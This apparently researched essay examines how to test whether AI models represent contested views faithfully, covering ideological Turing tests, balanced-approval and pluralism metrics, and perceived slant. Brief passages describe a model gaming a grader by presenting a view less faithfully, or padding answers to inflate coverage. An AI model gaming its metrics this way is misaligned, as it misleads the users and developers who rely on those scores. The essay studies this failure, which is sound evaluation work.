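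A model might even score higher by presenting a view less faithfully. The grader checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence, but the two sides of a real dispute do not always rely on the same kind of reason. A faithful case for legal euthanasia might cite surveys and experience from countries that allow it, while a faithful Catholic case against it would rest on the belief that life is not ours to end and cite no statistics. A grader could easily mark the second answer down for offering less evidence. Training the model to raise its score would then push it towards the argument from safeguards, which can be supported with studies and looks more like the answer on the other side. Nothing in Anthropic's results shows that this has happened.

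## Testing a rendition on people who hold the view

A developer who wants to know whether a model describes the views of Catholics or gun owners correctly can ask them. Anthropic and OpenAI do not do this in their published tests, but psychologists and bloggers have done it with texts that people wrote. Developers could use the same methods on models. Some of these tests asked people who hold a view whether they agreed with a text, and others asked them whether its author really held the view. People can agree with a steelman of their view and still doubt that its author holds it.

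### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

To measure agreement, Brand and colleagues recruited 600 people online: 100 vegans and 100 non-vegans, 100 supporters and 100 opponents of Covid-19 vaccines, and 100 people from each side of the Brexit vote. Each person imagined chatting with someone on their own side and wrote three reasons that person might give, then did the same for someone on the other side. This produced 3,600 reasons, half of them written on behalf of the other side.

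Another 1,200 people, 200 from each camp, then rated the reasons. Ten people from each side scored every reason from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), without knowing whether its author believed it. An outsider's reason met the absolute standard if an adherent chose 6 or 7. It met the relative standard if its score at least matched the average adherents gave their own side's reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

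| View, as rated by people who hold it | Average for reasons from its own side | Average for reasons from outsiders | Outsiders' reasons passing, relative standard | Outsiders' reasons passing, absolute standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| For vaccination | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccination | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
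| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |

Outsiders did fairly well. Their reasons scored lower than genuine ones for all six views, but never by more than 0.75 points. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low. Some genuine reasons would have failed the relative standard too, since they cannot all be above average.

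The researchers deliberately chose the words "might give". They assume that every view has a range of reasons behind it, some sound and some not, and they think open-mindedness means knowing that range rather than being able to build the best argument. The writers were therefore supposed to represent the view faithfully, and anyone who wrote a steelman had misread the task.

The question the raters answered suits that aim less well. Brand and colleagues put every reason into the first person, so "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles". A vaccine refuser who doesn't mind needles will disagree with that, even if she knows several people who refuse for that reason. The researchers point out that a group's members are also most likely to agree with the reasons the group gives most often. That is probably true in general, but the results for veganism show how poorly agreement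 can reflect what a group believes. Non-vegans gave the reasons *for* veganism an average of 4.55, slightly more than the 4.49 they gave the reasons against it, so no one could have told from their ratings which side they were on.

It also made the relative standard very easy to meet. An average of 4.49 rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so vegans could pass by writing reasons that non-vegans merely didn't reject.

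Before writing, the participants in the veganism and Brexit groups had rated people on the other side. Those who passed the test thought better of their opponents than those who failed, though the difference was mostly small. On Brexit, an estimated 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, against 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, against 44% of those who failed. Under the relative standard, the shares were 58% and 56%. The gap under the absolute standard may simply reflect which side people were on, because non-vegans met that standard far more often than vegans did. People who often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

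### Spotting the impostor

Caplan wanted readers to vote on who was faking, which tests whether they can tell real believers from imitators. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a large test of this kind by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. In 2019 they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party. Half, chosen at random, had to pretend to belong to the other party. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, for a bonus of up to $4.

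The readers did about as well as chance at telling real statements from fake ones. They accepted too many statements as real, and Democrats were no better at spotting people posing as Democrats than people posing as Republicans. But the statements did differ, since a statistical program could sort real from fake about 70% of the time. The result may therefore reflect the readers' lack of skill as much as the writers' skill. One commenter objected that this wasn't really a Turing test, because the readers couldn't question the writers.

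For *The straw man effect* (2022), by contrast, Mike Yeomans paid partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against Barack Obama's health care law, and they did not imitate their opponents well. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest that the choice of issue may explain the different results.

Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, ran the best-known informal tests. In the first, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, fifteen atheists and Christians answered four questions as atheists and four as Christians, and readers voted on who was genuine. *Christian Round Winners* (Libresco, 2012) reports that Libresco's Christian answers convinced 78% of the 93 Christian judges that she was a Christian, more than any real Christian's did, while one real Christian convinced only 30%.

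These votes offer some evidence on whether proponents are harder to fool than other people. If we leave out one writer whose label is unclear, Christian judges accepted the real Christians 59% of the time on average and the atheists 49%. Atheist judges accepted the real Christians 53% of the time and the atheists 55%. So the Christian judges could tell the difference to some extent, but the atheist judges could not. This fits the usual reason for asking proponents, but it rests on 14 entries, and the much larger study of Democrats and Republicans found no such advantage.

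Judges often relied on odd clues. Libresco recalls in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* that one Catholic did very well posing as an atheist because many atheist judges thought no Christian would enjoy the webcomic *SMBC*. Caplan, who also voted, explained his guesses on Econlib (2011). He took mentions of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussion of the problem of evil as a sign of a fake. That argument asks why a good God would allow suffering. Caplan thought Christians took it very seriously, but he had rarely heard atheists emphasize it. If he was right, the problem of evil is a steelman of atheism for a Christian audience, and it would mark its author as an outsider even though plenty of atheists would agree with it.

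Other informal tests suggest that pretending is easy. In August 2015 a member of LessWrong asked 53 judges to tell vegetarians from meat-eaters in 13 short texts, and about 51% of their guesses were right. In another blogger's test on social justice, described in Amptoons' *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, one writer convinced 75% of readers that he opposed the movement he actually supported. Among the supporters' honest entries, his tied for the one readers most often called fake, perhaps because he had written it in a hurry.

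### What researchers have tried with models

Studies in which adherents judge a model's account of their view are rare, and the few similar ones measure something else. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* had seven Christian scholars grade seven AI platforms' answers to seven religious questions that people often type into Google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Does God exist?" According to slides in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), two platforms nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away, and three presented several religions' views. The Chinese model DeepSeek gave the most orthodox answers.

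Gloo's *Can We Trust AI with the Truth About Faith?* explains that the Christian scholars graded these answers against the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century summary of Christian belief, and historic Protestant confessions. They were not asking whether a Christian could have written the answers. A Catholic might well reject an answer to "What is the Gospel?" that agreed with the Protestant confessions. The Gospel Coalition itself says that answers should come from "the consensus of its adherents", which seven scholars cannot establish. The questions also did not ask for the Christian view, so a platform lost marks if it answered "Does God exist?" with arguments on both sides, which is the balanced answer that OpenAI and Anthropic want.

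CEFE-AI (2026), a consortium of universities, aims to measure how AI systems represent the world's faiths. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that its researchers collected 11,250 ratings from 1,125 American adults. The ratings measured whether people expected religion to come up in answers about topics such as grief and marriage, not whether the answers described a religion correctly. The benchmark in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) uses a model grader that gives full marks for any mention of religion, even if the answer gets Islam badly wrong. *FaithfulBench* (2026) covers eight traditions and tests whether a model's advice upholds the user's own faith, rather than how well the model describes that faith to an outsider.

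Studies of whether model text passes as human have mostly not limited the judges to people who hold the view being presented. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), a cross-section of the British public rated how authentic the models' answers were, whether or not the raters supported the politician being impersonated. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), people read lists of words describing American partisans and guessed whether a person or OpenAI's GPT-3 had written them. They attributed nearly 40% of each kind of list to a computer. This shows that GPT-3 could describe partisans much as other people do, but partisans may describe themselves differently.

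### A protocol for models

A developer could combine the better parts of these tests. It would first recruit people who hold the view and establish what they believe before showing them anything. One group would answer the same question as the model, such as "Why do you oppose gun licensing?", at about the same length. The developer should not tell this group that anyone will judge whether they are genuine. A commenter on *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* noticed that real Christians who know about the test have a reason to write what a typical Christian would say. That makes the test easier for an impostor, who only has to match a stereotype.

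Next, the developer would mix the model's texts with the genuine ones, remove anything that reveals the source, and show them to a second group of adherents. The mixture should include a few caricatures. If the judges accept those too, they are not reading carefully, and their judgments of the model's texts are weak evidence.

The judges would answer three questions about each text:

1. Could one of us have written this?
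2. Do I agree with it?
3. What is missing?

There is a precedent for separating the first two questions in Gamba and colleagues, whose judges decided separately who had the best argument and who was pretending. Asking about recognition first should make a judge less likely to call a text genuine just because she likes it. The third question is for finding omissions, which the other two can miss. A Catholic might accept a paragraph about caring for the dying as something a Catholic could write, and still want to add that life is a gift from God.

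The genuine texts are the baseline for all three answers, because adherents reject a good deal of what their own side writes. In a 1972 experiment described on Econlib (2013), supporters of the Vietnam War rejected as too extreme 16 of 40 statements that opponents had written in their name. They also rejected 11 of 40 statements by fellow supporters, so the first figure alone would make the opponents' statements look much worse than they were.

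Brand and colleagues removed sarcasm and insults from the reasons their writers gave before anyone rated them, so "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" became a plain first-person statement. A developer testing a model should leave such remarks in its text, because they are failures the test should catch.

A longer version would let the judges ask follow-up questions, as Caplan proposed. They could ask the model, speaking as a gun owner, whether it would accept licensing if the licence were free and took five minutes. A model that had argued from cost and paperwork would have to answer yes or change its reasons. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives some reason to expect models to handle such questions badly. Models playing particular survey participants matched those people's confidence in their religious beliefs. But when a trusted expert called the mechanism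 behind a belief "a mystery", the real participants became less confident and the models did not.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests two of a model's answers about gun licensing on 400 gun owners who oppose licensing. The numbers are made up. Each owner reads four genuine texts, drawn from a pool of 40, and one of the model's answers, so 200 owners judge each answer.

The model's first answer is that licensing costs a lot, burdens law-abiding people, and takes police away from violent crime. Its second answer is that a government with a list of gun owners can one day use it to take their guns, and that nobody should need permission to exercise a right.

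| Text | "I agree" | "One of us could have written this" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts, average | 68% | 74% |
| Model's answer about cost | 84% | 31% |
| Model's answer about the list | 70% | 69% |

The answer about cost wins easily on agreement alone, and it would also beat the genuine texts under the relative standard that Brand and colleagues used. But most judges do not believe that a gun owner wrote it. When asked what is missing, 130 of the 200 mention the list. The developer learns that the model's answer makes a point gun owners accept but omits the one they care about.

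The score is high because the text leaves out reasons that some of these gun owners reject. Suppose that 90% of them think licensing wastes money, 70% fear the list, and 60% think a right needs no permission. A text that mentions only money would be fully accepted by 90% of them. If the three beliefs are independent, only 38% would fully accept a text that gives all three reasons (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6). The fuller text is more faithful, but a model trained to maximise agreement would learn to mention only money.

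A steelman written for outsiders also tends to be widely acceptable, because it leaves out the premises outsiders reject, which are often the ones adherents disagree about among themselves. But what remains may not persuade anyone.

Recognition can mislead in the other direction, because judges may reward clichés. A model could probably raise its recognition score by mentioning tyranny and the Founding Fathers in every answer about guns. The recognition and agreement questions therefore work best together. High agreement with low recognition suggests a steelman. High recognition with low agreement suggests either a stereotype or a faithful account of a minority within the group.

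### Sample size, factions and style

Unlike in most experiments, a small sample makes the hoped-for result easier to get here, because a model passes when the judges fail to tell its texts from genuine ones. Bored or careless judges also make passing easier. With 200 judges, a score of 31% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is clearly below 74%. With 20 judges, the margin would be about 20 points. The second answer's 69% is too close to 74% for this test to separate them, and reliably detecting a gap that small would take roughly 1,300 judgments of each kind of text.

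More judges cannot make up for too few texts, though. In Libresco's test a real Christian convinced only 30% of Christians, so a single answer that scores 31% might just be unlucky. The developer should check how often genuine texts score that low, and test many of the model's answers, on several views, before drawing conclusions about it. This would be far slower than running a model grader on thousands of pairs, but a developer could use the adherents' verdicts on a sample to check whether the grader is reliable.

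Factions complicate both recruiting and scoring. Libresco wrote stranger questions for her second test, and several atheists then called each other fakes or simply wrong. A liberal Christian complained that her honest answer had done badly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. If a developer recruits mainly conservative Christians, a model that describes liberal Christianity accurately will fail. Averaging all the judges' verdicts can hide this disagreement between factions. If 90% of one faction and 20% of an equally large one recognised a text as their view, it would score 55% overall.

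It is better to ask the judges which faction they belong to and report each faction's results separately. The phrase "one of us" helps a little, since a conservative Catholic can recognise a liberal Catholic's reasoning without sharing it, but some conservatives will say that the liberal is not one of them. Models may also need explicit instructions to speak for a smaller faction. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that a model playing a member of a group tends to repeat the group's most commonly cited views, and that minority views disappear.

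Readers can recognize a model's imitation by its style even when it gives the right reasons. In a small evaluation in *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 people compared a model's reply in a Twitter conversation with the real person's reply. When the model was given the original conversation, seven people found the real reply more representative of the speaker, five chose the model's, and three saw no difference. When it was given only a paraphrase without the informal style, 14 chose the real reply and nobody chose the model's.

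A rendition can also sound like a real proponent while giving poor reasons. One person who tried the Democrat and Republican test online said they had judged a statement real because it was long and rambling and told a very specific local story. A model could easily invent a story like that, such as one about a rifle inherited from a grandfather. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes Turing's original test as an exacting measure of how well a model can deceive people, which is not a skill an assistant needs to explain gun owners' views to a stranger.

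The developer can reduce the problem by asking the genuine writers for reasons instead of stories, and by putting every text into the same plain prose. But rewriting can change what a text says. Claude Haiku, for example, reversed a student's reason about self-driving cars while correcting the grammar. The genuine writers should therefore approve the plain versions of their texts before anyone judges them.

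## Whether opposing sides can approve of the same answer

A gun owner can say whether a paragraph about licensing describes gun owners correctly. But a balanced answer also includes the case for licensing, and people on both sides read the whole answer. Each side may think its own paragraph is accurate and still find the answer unfair, perhaps because the other side gets the last word. Developers who want balanced answers therefore also need to know whether people who disagree can approve of the same answer.

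Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no answer can be fully neutral. A moderate answer still takes a position, and refusing to answer helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility. In practice, training text and human raters are also biased, and a model that is neutral on average will sometimes produce a slanted answer by chance.

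They describe eight ways developers can still approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Four of these apply to a single answer: the model can refuse, change the subject to a related fact, present all reasonable views, or take a position and label it as slanted. The other four apply to whole systems or to the market, and include giving every user the same answer and offering people many models with different leanings.

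Each approximation has drawbacks. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model avoids the question by stating that schools now get 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%. Presenting all reasonable views tells the user the most, but it makes the answer long, requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and can make a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one. Fisher and colleagues help a developer choose between refusing and giving several views. They say less about which of two balanced answers is better, and a developer needs a measure to decide that.

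### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, suggests asking the people who disagree whether an answer "fairly includes their perspective". In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he says that as many people as possible on each side should agree that it does, and that the percentage should be the same on each side. He calls this maximum equal approval.

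Under maximum equal approval, an answer may persuade people, provided that both sides consider it fair. Stray rejects a simpler definition, under which a neutral model never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train such a model by measuring how people intend to vote before and after they talk to it and penalising any change, but the model would then have to hide or misstate every good argument that might persuade the user.

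Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the idea into a formula. Let s₁(y) be one side's approval of an answer y, and s₂(y) the other side's. Some answers are wasteful, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other any less. The answers that remain after discarding the wasteful ones form the Pareto frontier. The formula picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

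y* = the y on the Pareto frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose a developer tests five answers to the question "Should gun owners need a licence?" The figures are invented.

| Answer | Approval among opponents of licensing | Approval among supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 45% | 30 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| C | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| E | 48% | 74% | 26 |

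Answer D has no gap, but both sides prefer C, so D is not on the frontier. C has the smallest gap of the other four, so it wins. Adding the two percentages would not have produced a single winner, because B and C both total 130.

If a developer could test every possible wording, the frontier would normally contain exactly one answer that both sides approve of equally, because moving along it always raises one side's approval and lowers the other's. With only a few answers, the formula can go wrong. Suppose there are just two, one with 80% approval from one side and 60% from the other, and a second with 55% and 62%. The formula picks the second, which lowers one side's approval by 25 points to raise the other's by 2. A rule based only on the less satisfied side's approval would pick the first. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data and found that the choice made little difference.

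They want both sides to approve equally because they think the purpose of neutrality is to keep opponents trusting the same source, as a mediator must. They also want each side's strongest arguments, and cite Mill in support. They would exclude manipulation, but there is no widely accepted standard for where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so they leave that judgment to the two sides. They want people to mark an answer down if it argues weakly for their own side or misleadingly for the other. This would produce a kind of steelman that must satisfy both a view's proponents and its opponents.

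Equal approval gives a small group as much say as a large one. Stray and colleagues mostly see this as an advantage, because minorities often have less power. They acknowledge the objection that treating unequal sides alike can preserve an unjust status quo, but reply that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker.

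### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues studied how much approval an answer can get on 20 American issues that depend mainly on values, including abortion, gun control, deportation and school vouchers. For each issue, they sorted people into two sides by their answers to a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, rather than by party. Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative positions across the issues they saw.

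The researchers then adapted ten questions per issue, nearly all from real Reddit posts. Some were neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?") and others were loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Five models gave their default answers to each question, and GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer. To make the balanced answer, GPT-5.4 shortened its two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and added a brief opening and a close that took no side. The researchers varied which side came first. The 1,600 answers (20 issues × 10 questions × 8 answers) were about 150 words each.

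The 7,434 participants each read four answers on different issues, without knowing which model had written them or how the researchers had prompted it. They rated each answer on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with "neither agree nor disagree" at 0.5 and "agree" at 0.75. A score of 0.68 is therefore a little below "agree" and does not mean that 68% of people approved.

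| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally. These answers were on the Pareto frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and were the strongest candidate for maximum equal approval on 12. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Liberals approved of four models' default answers more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT.

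Grok's results show why the formula requires more than equal approval. Its default answers pleased both sides about equally, but on 19 issues some other kind of answer pleased both sides at least as much and one side more. Its small average gap also hides gaps in opposite directions, since liberals liked its answers more on abortion and conservatives liked them more on deportation.

The comparison is better evidence about the effect of instructions than about differences between models. GPT wrote both the balanced answers and the most lopsided default ones, so a developer could apparently remove most of the gap by asking for two equal paragraphs. Nobody tested balanced answers from the other four models. The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. About 186 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, or roughly 90 per side. If individual ratings typically vary by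 0.3, each side's score could be off by about 0.06, and an error that large would often change which answer wins.

Surprisingly, each side's approval was on average less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued its own case. Agreement that the answer was *fair* fell by 2% at most. Approval fell much more on some issues, reaching a 26% drop for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services.

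Stray and colleagues attribute the large losses to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. Some participants did say this, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But sides of equal length can differ in quality, and the shortening could have removed the reason that mattered most to abortion's opponents. A follow-up study could ask people on each side to rate the paragraph presenting their own view, and then the whole answer. A low rating for the paragraph would suggest that it presented their view poorly, while a drop only for the whole answer would support the researchers' explanation.

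Complaints about false balance were rare overall. Participants gave very low ratings to 4% of the balanced answers, 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. A model sorted the comments explaining very low ratings of balanced answers. By its count, 10% complained that the answer treated two unequal sides as equal, which is about one in every 250 readings of a balanced answer. Twice as many said that the answer was unclear, plausibly because it had to cover a dispute in 150 words.

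### What the ratings say about the three norms

Even when GPT argued for a participant's own side, the average rating was only about 0.75, or plain "agree". GPT's arguments may have been weak or unfaithful to that side's views. It may also be that people rarely give the highest rating to anything an AI writes, or that they dislike one-sided answers even when they agree with them. The study included no texts by real proponents as a baseline, and earlier tests on adherents found that people reject much of what their own side writes.

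The researchers told GPT to argue "from the perspective of" one side and to state that side's arguments as facts. They did not ask for the reasons most proponents give or for the best reasons available. A steelman and a faithful account might have scored differently, but nobody compared them.

Participants who agreed with one of the seven statements, such as "This AI response includes my view", tended to agree with the others, and Stray and colleagues conclude that all seven measure the same underlying attitude. This suits their purposes, because people who approve of an answer also tend to trust the AI and say they would use it again. But it makes the ratings less useful for studying fidelity, because they cannot separate people who liked an answer from people who found their view accurately described in it. A gun owner may well tick "includes my view" for a paragraph that mentions only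 the cost of licensing.

In written comments, 32% of participants who liked a one-sided answer praised it for expressing their view well, compared with 16% of those who liked a balanced answer. Participants praised balanced answers mostly for a respectful tone and for covering both sides. This is some evidence that people can approve of an answer as fair without thinking it expresses their view especially well.

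In the comments, 6% to 7% of critics objected that an answer applied cost-benefit reasoning to a moral question, which some found dehumanising. Catholics might make the same complaint about an assistant that replaced "life is a gift from God" with a secular argument about safeguards, even if the argument was sound.

### Which views an answer includes

Two sides often don't cover all the views on a question. Someone who wants stricter gun laws but firmly believes in the right to own a gun does not fit easily on either side. Overton pluralism is the aim of including every reasonable view on a question in one answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time.

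Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how close models come to this aim. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three questions out of 60. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups that agreed with one another. They counted a view as covered if the group that held it gave the answer an average of at least 4. The score is a simple fraction:

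coverage = number of views covered ÷ number of views held

They found six views on gun control. An answer that satisfied only the supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed group that wanted both regulation and gun rights (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. This score counts the mixed group's view as much as the majority's. A second version weights each view by how many participants hold it, under which the same answer would score 0.66.

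No model did well. Average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical answer satisfied the holders of about two in five views. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models satisfied its holders raised the average only to 0.69. Seven of the eight models did worse on the weighted score than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because people who share a view do not always agree on whether an answer represents it.

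Each question had about 60 participants, so a view held by 5% of them is rated by only about three people who hold it. One generous reader could decide whether that view counts as covered. The averages over 60 questions are more reliable, but the score for a minority view on a particular issue means very little.

These results look much worse than PARETO's, but the gap is smaller than it seems. A rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 on PARETO's scale. GPT's balanced answers scored 0.68 and 0.69, so by that standard they would on average have covered neither side. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, and one asked about approval while the other asked about representation. Still, both suggest that people find current answers acceptable more often than they find their own view fully represented.

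An answer can also include too much. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of an answer's views that people actually hold or consider defensible:

validity = number of supported views in the answer ÷ number of all views in the answer

Suppose people hold six views on a question and an answer presents five, four of which match views people hold. The answer's coverage is 4/6 (0.67) and its validity is 4/5 (0.8). A model can raise an answer's coverage by listing as many views as possible, but validity will fall as it adds views nobody holds. It can also pad an answer by stating one view in two ways, so an evaluator has to remove duplicates before counting.

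If an assistant charitably reinterprets the Catholic objection to euthanasia as a milder view that few people hold, its coverage score falls because the answer omits a real view, and its validity score falls because the answer adds a doubtful one. Coverage alone would show only the omission. Neither score measures whether the answer gives the right reasons for a view. An answer that attributes opposition to gun licensing entirely to the paperwork still counts as including that opposition, unless the evaluator divides views by their reasons as well as their conclusions.

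In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to raise coverage, rewarding them for matching a list of reference perspectives, keeping the perspectives distinct, and using a set format. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched more of the references than a 20-billion-parameter model that did not have this training. But a machine wrote the references, and people only reviewed them afterwards. The rewards also don't directly penalize a distinct view that nobody holds, so the training protects coverage better than validity.

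*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer of the views found in real online discussions once users reveal their beliefs. A user who asks about abortion and mentions opposing it may therefore get a narrower answer, even without requesting one.

Adding a view never lowers an answer's coverage, but it can lower approval, because other groups may dislike the new view and everyone has more to read. Stray and colleagues suggest limiting an answer to a fixed number of sides and guaranteeing a place to any like-minded group that is large enough. With four sides, for example, a group would need a quarter of the population. This gives a developer a clear rule, but it ignores the quality of each group's arguments, so a small group with an unusually good argument would not be guaranteed a place.

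### Perceived slant

Researchers can ask people which side an answer favours instead of whether it includes their view. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had Americans compare the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations for the study. Both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

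Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats saw it too, so conservative suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the finding. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, people could not tell the slant of Google's models from neutral.

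One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, and people judged it left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Across the study, a short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, and people trusted them more.

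The neutral answers also used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, so it is somewhat unclear what people were rewarding. An answer that gives both sides' best arguments should seem less slanted, but so might one that only says the issue is complex. A refusal would show no slant, but it would tell the reader nothing about either side.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with these slant ratings for the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most views on the political questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the other study. The researchers suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving views out, and that an answer with several definite views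 can seem biased. That is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. The result does show that developers cannot assume a model that seems neutral includes everyone's views.

### Whether approval measures accuracy or comfort

A weakness of all these ratings is that people may approve of an answer because it is pleasant to read. PARETO offers some evidence of this. GPT wrote the conservative and liberal arguments under the same instructions, yet each side rated the argument it agreed with about 0.27 higher than the opposing side did. Approval therefore depends a good deal on whether the reader agrees. A vague answer might do well with both sides because it contains nothing that either would dislike.

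Harrison reports that Hall accepts people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral, or a correct one as slanted. Hall thinks some facts and principles may have to take priority over perceptions of slant. A test's word limit can also affect how balanced a model looks. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun of the Washington Post's test of default answers. GPT-5.5 was about as one-sided as the newspaper had reported, but the result changed without the 30-word limit on answers. With so little space, a model may have to choose between answering the question and describing both sides.

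Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, which have no single correct answer. They add that most real controversies involve values somewhere, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. They also expect maximum equal approval to encourage accuracy, because if an answer misleads readers in favour of one side, the other side should object and the answer will lose its equal approval.

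This would work best for errors that one side can recognise and has reason to resent. Supporters of gun control will probably notice if an answer says they want to ban all guns. Few readers on either side would notice a wrong figure for the number of licences issued last year, and both sides might accept a flattering falsehood about their country. Participants in PARETO also rated answers as they read them in a short survey, which gave them little reason to check anything.

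The researchers leave the effect on accuracy to future work. They could test it easily with their published materials by adding a false statistic to one side's paragraph and checking whether approval falls, and on which side.

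## Where models distort views or make them alike

Approval ratings can miss a distortion that readers like or cannot recognise. Researchers can look for distortion more directly by comparing models' writing with people's, or by changing one feature of a request and checking how the answer changes. They have found evidence that a model can describe a group as outsiders imagine it, give everyone the same few arguments, argue better for some positions than for others, or change its answer to suit the user's wording. Most of the studies had models answer surveys, write essays or hold debates, and few had them explain a view to someone who does not hold it. The results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong for an assistant's users.

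### Groups as outsiders imagine them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, call this fault misportrayal. They recruited 3,200 participants to cover 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. They then told four models to speak from the perspective of each group, and used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or those of people imitating them.

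When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models came closer to the outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). They did so in 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. On political questions, they came closer to the outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision but only 15 of 48 for White people. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to "fully see the images of crowds at the border", though presumably few people with impaired vision would start with that.

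Wang and colleagues think the cause is the training text, which rarely shows who wrote it. A text that names a group may well be by an outsider. If they are right, the fault should be much worse for some contested views than for others. Gun owners and Catholics write a lot about themselves under those names. But the Amish write very little online, so outsiders probably wrote most of what a model has learned about why Amish parents take their children out of school at 14.

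These four models date from 2023, but later studies had similar results. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Venkit, Li and colleagues audited characters invented by three newer models, including GPT-4o. According to Penn State, they questioned more than 1,500 of these characters, whose answers contained more of the stereotyped language that people use about minorities than answers from real people with similar backgrounds did. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared human answers in Bangladesh with models' imitations of people of different religions, genders and political affiliations. The human answers scored higher in every category.

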